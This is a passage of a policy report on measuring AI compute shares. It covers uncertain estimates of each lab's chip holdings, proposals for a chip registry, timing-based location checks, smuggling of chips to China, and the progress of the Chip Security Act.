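The evidence for these numbers is thin. For the cloud half, Epoch AI reasons that Gemini probably took up less than half of Google Cloud's compute, because businesses used Google's Gemini models less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The investment firm Menlo Ventures gives the same ranking. For the internal half, Epoch AI uses "Alphabet-level activities", a line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mostly of shared AI research. That line came to $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of OpenAI's research and development budget. Alphabet does not say how much of it was spent on compute. If half was, DeepMind would have had over 1 million H100e for research alone, which Epoch AI thinks may be too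 high.

SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind, while Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. These figures are hard to reconcile because they would leave only about 10% for Search, advertising, the consumer version of Gemini and everything else. They could measure different things, since the finance chief did not specify whether "half" referred to dollars, power or computing speed.

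The AI lab's share of Meta's compute is no easier to estimate. In early 2025, Meta forecast that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes recommending posts and advertisements. The lab could still have received more than half of the AI spending, because core spending also covers equipment that has nothing to do with AI. If 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and 51% of the total went to the core business, recommendation systems might have received as little as 30% of the AI spending.

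Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the lab got about half of the compute Meta added in 2025. Epoch AI uses a median of 52% for the lab's share, with a range of 33% to 81%, and describes the choice as "vibe-sy". The median implies that the lab has about 890,000 H100e of Meta's own chips.

Meta had also begun to rent chips from cloud companies, including CoreWeave. In a filing, CoreWeave reported that only two customers each provided more than 10% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta must therefore have been paying CoreWeave less than about $800 million a year, a third of their contract's full annual value. Including rented chips raises the median estimate for Meta's lab to 996,000 H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

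The upper end of the interval for Meta's lab is 2.7 times the lower end, and for DeepMind it is 2.5 times. If each parent company disclosed exactly how it divided its running chips, both ratios would fall to about 1.7 or 1.8.

### SpaceXAI's known sites

The estimate for SpaceXAI is much tighter because nearly all of its compute was at two campuses whose chips SpaceX has described publicly. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 Blackwells. Together these chips equal 554,000 H100e, a figure Epoch AI treats as certain.

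The main uncertainty is when a second batch of 110,000 Blackwells came online at Colossus 2. The batch was online by April 2026, and Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that some of it was already running at the end of December. Epoch AI also adds between 30,000 and 122,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented compute, and checks this range against the spending in SpaceX's stock-market filing.

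Epoch AI has published two versions of the result. Its September 9, 2026 announcement gives a median of 615,000 H100e, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The methodology page, which shows the current run of the model, gives a median of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Epoch AI's changelog lists only the initial release on September 3, so it does not explain the difference. The methodology page's figures are better to use because the announcement's lower bound is below the 554,000 H100e that SpaceX's own statements support, even without counting other sites.

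### The estimates together

The table gives compute at the end of 2025 in millions of H100e. The last column is the top of each interval divided by the bottom.

| Actor | Counted by | Median | 90% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | use | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | use | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | use | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | use | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
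| SpaceXAI | use | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 |
| Google | ownership | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | 1.4 |
| Microsoft | ownership | just under 3.5 | none given | – |
| Amazon | ownership | about 2.5 | none given | – |
| Meta | ownership | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | 1.5 |
| Oracle | ownership | just over 1 | none given | – |
| CoreWeave | ownership | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | 1.1 |

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch's April estimates without their intervals, so the figures are less exact than they look. The article also describes Amazon's fleet as split between AMD's chips and Amazon's own. Epoch AI knows of no major purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon, so "AMD" is probably a mistake for Nvidia. The totals still hold up, because with Google's and Meta's they add up to about 71% of the world's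 compute, the share that Epoch gives for the five hyperscalers.

CoreWeave's interval is very narrow because the company's disclosures are detailed. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the estimated fleet should have earned $4.9 billion in rent in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Even so, the published calculation is inconsistent about how many GPUs CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. The median of 852,000 H100e includes these GPUs. The explanation gives 79,000 of them, but the stated total of 520,000 GPUs allows for fewer than 25,000. The 79,000 figure appears to count all the GPUs CoreWeave would install in the following quarter. If CoreWeave had 79,000 uninstalled GPUs, it would have owned nearly 1 million H100e, far above the top of the interval.

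The errors in the estimates for different owners are also linked, as Epoch AI points out, because the estimates for Nvidia's customers all come from dividing up the same sales total. This makes the customers' shares of world compute more certain than their holdings. Suppose a company owns 21% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia is estimated to have sold, and no other chips. It has 2.73 million H100e, or 13.7% of a world total of 20 million. If Nvidia actually sold 10% more, the company's holding also rises by 10%, but its share of the larger world total rises only to 14.1%.

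The estimate of OpenAI's compute comes from the company's own power figure, so an error in the world total does not cancel out when calculating OpenAI's share. The uncertainty in that share combines the errors in the estimate and the world total.

### What the intervals leave out

An uncertainty interval accounts for errors in a model's inputs but not for mistakes in the model itself. For example, on April 15, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a calculation that had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake counted about 1 million H100 equivalents twice and inflated the world total by around 5%.

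How holdings are defined can affect an estimate as much as measurement uncertainty does. OpenAI's interval excludes the compute that Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models, and that compute could be as large as the distance from OpenAI's median to the top of the interval.

Several of the estimates also rely on the same two firms, so an error by either firm would affect more than one estimate. SemiAnalysis supplied the discount for hyperscalers, the rental prices for Meta's cloud compute, and opinions on how Google and Meta divide their chips. Omdia's 2024 figures influence both the Nvidia and AMD allocations.

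Estimates from outside Epoch do not fully solve this. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an earlier tally on the forum LessWrong, also relies on reports of how much of Nvidia's revenue came from four big customers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) has a more recent count of Nvidia GPUs by owner, which separates deployed chips from those still being installed or only announced. That distinction is useful for a cap, but the count covers only Nvidia's chips and can't be converted to H100e without a breakdown by chip type.

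Epoch AI's estimates leave out the leading Chinese developers. Epoch says it started with American companies because it knows that part of the industry better. It believes the five developers it covers had the most compute, so it probably has not left out a larger one. But if a Chinese company came close to a cap, no comparable estimate would be ready.

The most serious omission is everything since December 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, well over what it paid for cloud compute in all of 2025. With close to $40 billion a year, Anthropic could rent about 2.7 million H100e at last year's implied price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, but only about 1 million at the roughly $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

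Anthropic must be paying a mix of old and new prices, and the mix is not public. Power would be a better guide to its holdings, but only forecasts are available for 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that some third parties expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Even if Anthropic's fleet were no more efficient than in 2025, that much power would give it between 4.3 million and 5.2 million H100e, about four times the latest published estimate.

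## Build a chip registry

Outsiders infer holdings from revenue and megawatts because no public list shows who has which chips. A chip registry would be an official list, with an entry for each AI chip or batch, its owner and its location, updated on every transfer. If the entries were complete, finding a share would be bookkeeping:

actor's holding = chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed

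world total = chips made − chips destroyed

All chips count at their rated speed, and every term covers the period up to the same date. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, and company A sells 300,000 of them to company B, but neither reports the sale. The world total is still right, but A's measured share is 1.5 percentage points too high and B's is 1.5 points too low. If a factory instead fails to register 300,000 H100e, the total is too low and everyone else's measured share rises slightly, for example from 25% to 25.4%.

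### From wafer to scrap

The registry has to cover every chip that counts toward the world total. *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant AI hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends a fairly low speed threshold for data-center chips, because a registry costs little to run and makes later oversight much easier. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer GPUs, provided someone watched for stockpiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using standard speed tests such as MLPerf to decide which chips to cover. For a share cap, a chip's rated speed is safer than its test score, because poor software can lower the score.

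Each chip needs an identifier. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a physical one during production, though they say nobody has settled how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny accidental variations in the silicon. A printed serial number is cheaper, but an owner could copy it onto a second chip so that both appear in the registry as one.

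The best place for the first entry is the factory that makes the wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of a chip's circuits, called dies. A packaging plant later joins one or more dies with memory to make a finished chip. A registry that began at packaging would record each chip's exact model and speed but miss any dies that left the factory unpackaged. The registry therefore needs one entry for the dies and another for the chip made from them.

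After that, both the seller and buyer should report each transfer, so a mismatch reveals a missing report. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require 14 days' notice and official approval before any chips moved. Advance notice would suit a share cap because the regulator could calculate the buyer's new share before the chips arrived.

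Under the same draft, a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction. A share cap needs this rule too, or a company near its limit could write off chips and repair them later.

| Field | What it adds to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The chip's rating in H100e |
| Identifier | Protection against counting a chip twice or not at all |
| Date of manufacture | The chip's entry into the world total |
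| Owner and ultimate parent | The ownership share of each corporate group |
| Country and site | A state's share, and an address for inspectors |
| Status: in transit, stored or installed | The split between chips sold and operational compute |
| Date of each transfer | Holdings for any chosen date |
| Date of destruction | The chip's removal from both halves of the fraction |

None of these fields shows who rents a chip, so the registry supports a test of ownership but not a test of use.

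Inspectors can check the entries by sampling. If a fraction *p* of the chips in a building is missing from the registry and inspectors scan *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one unregistered chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5,000 of the 500,000 chips on a campus are unregistered, scanning 500 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspectors have to choose chips from the racks and look them up in the registry. Starting from the registry would only reveal registered chips that are missing, and a company trying to stay under a cap has a reason to leave chips unregistered. Sampling also can't find chips in an undeclared building.

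### Where to count

Cheng (2024) studied a possible American chip registry in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so Cheng concluded that the government could register new chips by working with only two or three companies.

A registry based on Nvidia's and AMD's sales would be simple but incomplete, because it would miss the chips that Google and Amazon design, mainly for their own data centers. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia and AMD chips provided only about 70% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Counting chips at the factory would capture most of the rest, because TSMC makes chips for all four companies.

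According to the draft agreement, TSMC makes most AI chips with versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

Memory sales provide a separate check on the registry. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are the three companies that make it, according to American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so a million unregistered H100s would leave 80 million GB that the three suppliers had sold but that matched no registered chip.

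An actor is unlikely to evade the count by building a secret factory. Sastry and colleagues call chips from such a factory "ghost chips" and argue that advanced factories are too hard to build for anyone to make ghost chips near the state of the art. A known factory might still under-report how many chips it makes. Inspectors could catch this by installing instruments on its equipment or by comparing its purchases of materials with its declared output.

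### The dies that reached Huawei

A factory can also report its output accurately but name the wrong owner. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, although US export rules restrict Huawei from buying such technology. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had reportedly ordered a matching chip. Fortune (2025) dates the suspension to October. Sophgo said it had no direct business relationship with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*.

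The best figure for the scale comes from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis's estimate of over 2.9 million, reported by The Decoder, is compatible with this because the officials gave only a minimum. SemiAnalysis analyst Dylan Patel said that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, according to a press report copied to the industry forum SemiWiki.

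CSIS estimates that a wafer has room for about 80 of these dies, according to another SemiWiki post. Two million dies would therefore have taken at least 25,000 wafers, so this was a large industrial order rather than a small diversion.

The headline in Tom's Hardware and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* both call the dies "chips". The difference matters because each Huawei 910C contains two dies, so two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs if none fail. According to the think tank CFR, researchers at DeepSeek concluded that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. At that rough conversion rate, the dies amount to about 600,000 H100e. That is only 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, but more than half of what Epoch AI attributes to all Chinese owners.

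A registry that began with finished chips would probably have missed these dies when they left TSMC. One that began with wafers would have listed them under Sophgo, so the world total would have been right but Huawei's share too low. A further rule that every die must appear in a registered chip or a record of destruction within a fixed period, such as six months, could have exposed the error. Sophgo would then have had to account for over 2 million dies, without anyone needing to take a Huawei processor apart.

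### Comparing the proposals

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an international registry as a ledger of chip transfers that officials could audit to find diverted chips. Later proposals are more detailed but serve different purposes. Cheng's was meant mainly to help enforce US export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to be able to pause large training runs, and the draft agreement would prohibit such runs.

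| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Main gap for a share cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | Transfers of advanced AI chips | Few details of the entries |
| Cheng | Chip sellers and owners, to the US government | New chips and later transfers | Transfers between foreign companies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chipmakers, factories and later owners | Output and sales, then each chip's owner, location and declared use | Depends on a new international body |
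| The draft agreement | Governments | Location, type, number and identifiers of chips in clusters above 16 H100e | No field for the owner |

The draft agreement's register does not record who owns the chips, which is understandable because the agreement limits training runs wherever they happen. The register could therefore give a state's share by location, but not a company's share. Governments would file it within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. A share cap would also require all governments' updates to describe the same date.

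The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues comes closest to what a company cap needs. It includes one register of factory output and another that records each change in a chip's ownership. Auditors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and large buyers' purchase records. They would also track the equipment and materials that chip factories use, which would help reveal undeclared production.

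The American version would be the quickest to start, since a president could order BIS to create it, but resales abroad would be hard to cover. Cheng found precedents for making American companies report transfers of military technology, but none for making two foreign companies report a deal with each other. The government could threaten to cut off companies that refused, using the rule that extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, though Cheng expected allies to object to this as overreach. Cheng also observed that a registry would lay the groundwork for limiting how much compute particular organizations may have.

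### A census of chips already sold

A registry that covered only new chips would soon become useful. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made after the start date would account for about 62% of all compute after one year and 85% after two. But the older chips that make up the remaining 15% could still put a company over its cap, so a regulator would also need a census of them.

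A registry would naturally start with sales records, and under the draft agreement, chip designers and server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo would provide several years of them. Records from both are needed because Nvidia's might show only that Supermicro bought 10,000 GPUs, while Supermicro's would show which cloud company received them. Matching the two could identify many of the owners of the quarter of Nvidia's compute that Epoch AI cannot assign. It would not reveal later resales, so owners would also have to declare their holdings.

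Aarne and Petrie expect such a census to reach "very high coverage relatively easily", but give no percentage. They reason that a few multinational companies hold most of the chips, in a limited number of large data centers, and that export controls already require these companies to keep records. They admit that a census could not rule out secret government data centers, because a government could pressure companies to falsify their records.

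The draft agreement sets a timetable by cluster size. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years. Most chips would enter the registry early, because the largest clusters hold most of them. This timetable assumes that governments cooperate and have already located the big sites, so it would be too optimistic for a registry without their support.

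Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find. The draft puts the number already in China at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. A registry that missed a million of them would leave out 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That would be a small error in the world total, but it could leave out about half of the compute held by Chinese actors.

### What governments already record

Export licensing produces some of the records that a registry would need. A license application lists the intended recipient, the type of chip, and the chips' total processing performance. To comply with the 50% limit on sales to China, exporters must also count their American sales of the same chip model since its launch, according to a think tank memo, IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*.

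More sales will soon need a license. The November rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It also adds license requirements for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

These records miss a large share of AI compute, because most of it ends up in the United States and an American company does not need an export license to buy chips for use at home. Customs declarations fill some of the gap, since many chips enter the country in servers from abroad. But the declarations may list the server maker as the importer, and their product categories cover many goods besides AI chips.

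Licensing records are also hard for outsiders to obtain. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand information about the enforcement of AI chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

No government appears to have piloted a full registry. The closest proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which deals mainly with location verification but would also let the Commerce Department keep records of exported chips and their end users, according to Congress Docket. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

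The AI OVERWATCH bill in the U.S. Senate would address a different gap by requiring a license to reexport certain chips or transfer them within a foreign country, as well as to export them. A resale from one foreign company to another could then leave a record with the U.S. government, a kind of record for which Cheng found no precedent. Neither bill would register chips that stay in the United States.

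### Objections to a registry

**Trade secrets.** A complete registry would show how fast each company was expanding and which chips it preferred. Sastry and colleagues warn that pooled information about compute would attract commercial and government spies, and that an official who left for a competing firm could take valuable knowledge with them. The regulator could reduce the damage by publishing only each company's total. The draft agreement suggests that foreign inspectors check samples of sales records rather than all of them. Neither measure would protect companies if someone stole the whole database.

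An adversary who obtained the registry could use the chips' locations to choose targets for sabotage or attack. The largest data centers are already easy to find, but a registry would also list smaller and military ones. The regulator doesn't need addresses to calculate a company's share, so it could store them separately and release them only to inspectors. The 1991 START I treaty offers a precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

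**Cost.** According to Convergence Analysis, BIS was already severely underfunded in 2024 and might have been unable to enforce a registry without more money from Congress. But the number of entries should be manageable. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 cabinet normally move together, so one entry could cover about 182 H100e. The roughly 33 million H100e projected for 2026 would fill about 180,000 such cabinets. Inspections would probably cost much more than the database.

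**Privacy.** Sastry and colleagues worry that an oppressive government could misuse a registry's records. They suggest exempting small buyers and note that governments already track many private transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments above $10,000. An exemption for individuals would hardly affect a share cap, since few people own data-center chips.

**Chinese non-participation** is the hardest objection to answer, because China is moving production to factories that a Western registry could not inspect. TSMC reportedly made many of the dies in Huawei's 910C, but Epoch AI expects the new Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The 950 also uses Huawei's own memory, which would weaken the check on HBM.

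Outsiders would have to estimate SMIC's output from its capacity and its yield, the fraction of dies that work. A source told CSIS that SMIC's yield was about 20%, or 16 working dies per wafer. At a yield of 60%, the same wafers would produce three times as many working dies. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its relevant capacity for them, though it has other customers to supply.

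For now, the uncertainty would have little effect on a cap on American companies. Chinese designers had sold about 0.8 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the true figure were half or twice that, Google's ownership share would be 25.5% or 24%, instead of 25%. But the Chinese-designed share of the world total would range from 2% to nearly 8%. A registry without China could therefore support a ruling on Google long before it could support one on China.

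## Check where the chips are after sale

A registry entry can become false after the sale. A cloud company in Malaysia might register 10,000 GPUs, resell them to a buyer in China and keep reporting them as its own. Location verification is any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. It matters for a share cap mainly when the cap applies to countries, because their shares depend on where chips are. It can also help reveal changes of ownership, because a chip that has gone missing has probably changed owners too.

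### Timing a chip's reply

The cheapest way to check many chips at once is to time a signal. Modern data-center GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically. As Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back an authenticated reply. No signal can outrun light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

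maximum distance = delay × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore contacts a GPU that its owner has registered just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The signal covered at most 800 km there and back, so the GPU is within 400 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a round trip by fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds.

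A cautious regulator would use the speed of radio signals, about 300,000 km per second, in case someone found a faster route than fiber. The limit then grows to 600 km, which still rules out China.

Slow replies are much less informative. Indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own processing all add to the delay, so a reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Johor on a bad connection. A slow reply is a reason to repeat the test or send an inspector, but it doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip.

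The method is also too coarse for some borders. A circle of 400 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the chip that sent the 4-millisecond reply could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. More landmark servers would help, because the chip has to lie where all their circles overlap. But the Indonesian island of Batam is only about 20 km from Singapore, a round trip of 0.2 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could easily hide a difference that small. This would be a problem for a cap on each country's share, though it hardly matters for keeping chips out of China.

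GPS would be more precise, but Transformer notes that its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake. A timed reply is harder to fake from far away, as long as the chip's secret key stays inside the chip. If someone extracted the key, a device near the landmark server could reply in the chip's place.

The cost looks small. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is at most the price of a few hundred Nvidia B200 GPUs. It puts the necessary firmware update at under $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so a regulator might not need to build a separate network.

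### Inspections, declarations and fleet software

An inspector can establish which rack a chip is in, whatever its make and even if it has no network connection. However, inspections need staff and travel, and each one covers a site on a single day. They also work badly when the owner knows the date. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers with notice of an inspection disguised other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. Surprise visits would make this harder, as would checking a chip's cryptographic identity instead of the label on its server.

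A signed declaration from the owner costs almost nothing and can cover every chip. The regulator can ask for as much detail as it likes, but it has to trust the owner to report accurately. The main use of a declaration is legal, since a false one may be easier to prosecute than a resale through several countries. Inspectors can also use declarations to learn what they should expect to find.

In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that can estimate where its GPUs are, and at first let customers choose whether to use it. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the GPUs' health, integrity and inventory. Fleet Intelligence combines these data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate location.

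On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers can use the results to show auditors from BIS which chips they have and where. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells outside China by October 2025, so the tool covers less than 2% of them, and an even smaller share once later shipments are counted. The new requirement will increase coverage but leaves out hyperscalers and American cloud companies. It also would not catch chips that disappear before they reach a cloud company.

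The manufacturer has a conflict of interest, because it may lose any customer it reports. An official body could reduce the problem by running its own landmark servers and receiving the replies directly.

| Method | Precision | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | A few million dollars a year worldwide | Cannot reach offline chips, and a slow reply settles nothing |
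| Inspections | The exact rack | High, mostly for staff | Each covers one site on one day |
| Owners' declarations | Whatever the form asks for | Very low | Depend on the owner's honesty |
| Manufacturers' fleet software | An estimated location, with an inventory | Low once installed | One maker's chips, and the maker wants to keep its customers |

The methods work best together. Suppose cloud companies in one country have registered 300,000 H100e, and chips totaling 270,000 H100e reply fast enough to show that they are there. The country's holding is then between 270,000 and 300,000 H100e. Inspectors can concentrate on the remaining 30,000, some of which will be broken or offline. If the inspectors never find those chips, the regulator still has an upper limit on how much registered compute has left the country.

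### How much compute smugglers took to China

Export enforcement provides the best evidence of how wrong sales records can be about where chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is well above the 400,000 for Nvidia's official sales there.

The low end of the range comes from documented cases. Epoch AI added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and investigative journalism and reached nearly 300,000 H100e. The rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling, so the upper end is much less certain.

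The largest cases involve companies in the middle of the supply chain. In 2026 the US Justice Department accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Epoch AI cites another allegation, that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. A registry with location checks would provide this comparison of orders with installed chips for every company.

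Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 H100e if the servers contained H100s, or 150,000 if they contained B200s, at Epoch's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, so the true number is probably lower. This one route could account for perhaps a fifth of the median estimate at most. The trade figures also don't identify how many of the servers contained restricted chips.

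C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted individual shipments and identified 50 that carried restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian statistics.

An earlier study of the market in China by CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS described the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Combining several kinds of evidence, CNAS estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

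Tracing smuggled chips would not change the world total much, since it already includes them as Nvidia sales. Even finding all of them would only reassign compute from the unidentified owners of Nvidia chips to China, leaving Google's share unchanged.

Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e raises China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%. Representative Moolenaar's proposed limit works out to about 7.5% of the world total, so China would be under it if only official sales were counted and over it if the median estimate were added. At the low end of the smuggling estimate, China would still be under the limit, so a ruling on whether it had exceeded the limit would depend almost entirely on chips whose location nobody has verified.

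### The Chip Security Act

The main American attempt to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions.

Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the Act passes.

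Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the strictest option would make a GPU signal its location when it comes online. Since one mechanism is enough, Commerce could carry out the Act without measuring how long chips take to reply.

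The committee's version allows more time than the original did.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
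| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to the long deadlines and to the word "periodic". Audits at regular intervals give the owner time to prepare, and the definition doesn't require surprise visits. The deception Allen described suggests this gap is serious. Commerce could close it in its own rules.

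Two less prominent provisions would do more to help measure shares. Companies would have to tell BIS about any chip whose mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that the chip had not been diverted. The government would then learn how many chips were unaccounted for, not just how many cases ended in an indictment. The Act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep records of exported chips. These could include the chips' locations, which would make the records a partial registry.

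The Act's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to that bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

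Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures in the defense package, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The Act will therefore probably become law, though perhaps not in the committee's wording. On December 4, Faisal wrote that the package's text could appear within days and described the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

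### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it had joined other trade groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full technical review before any legislation. The groups argued that the requirements could cost too much and still fail to stop smuggling.

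The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Act, replies that prototypes already run on H100s and that Nvidia itself has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". It calls the trade groups' position a Catch-22, because they want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone may deploy it at that scale. It also points out that the Act allows audits for offline data centers, so Commerce would not have to make timed replies work everywhere.

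Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia takes a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the representatives never put it in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

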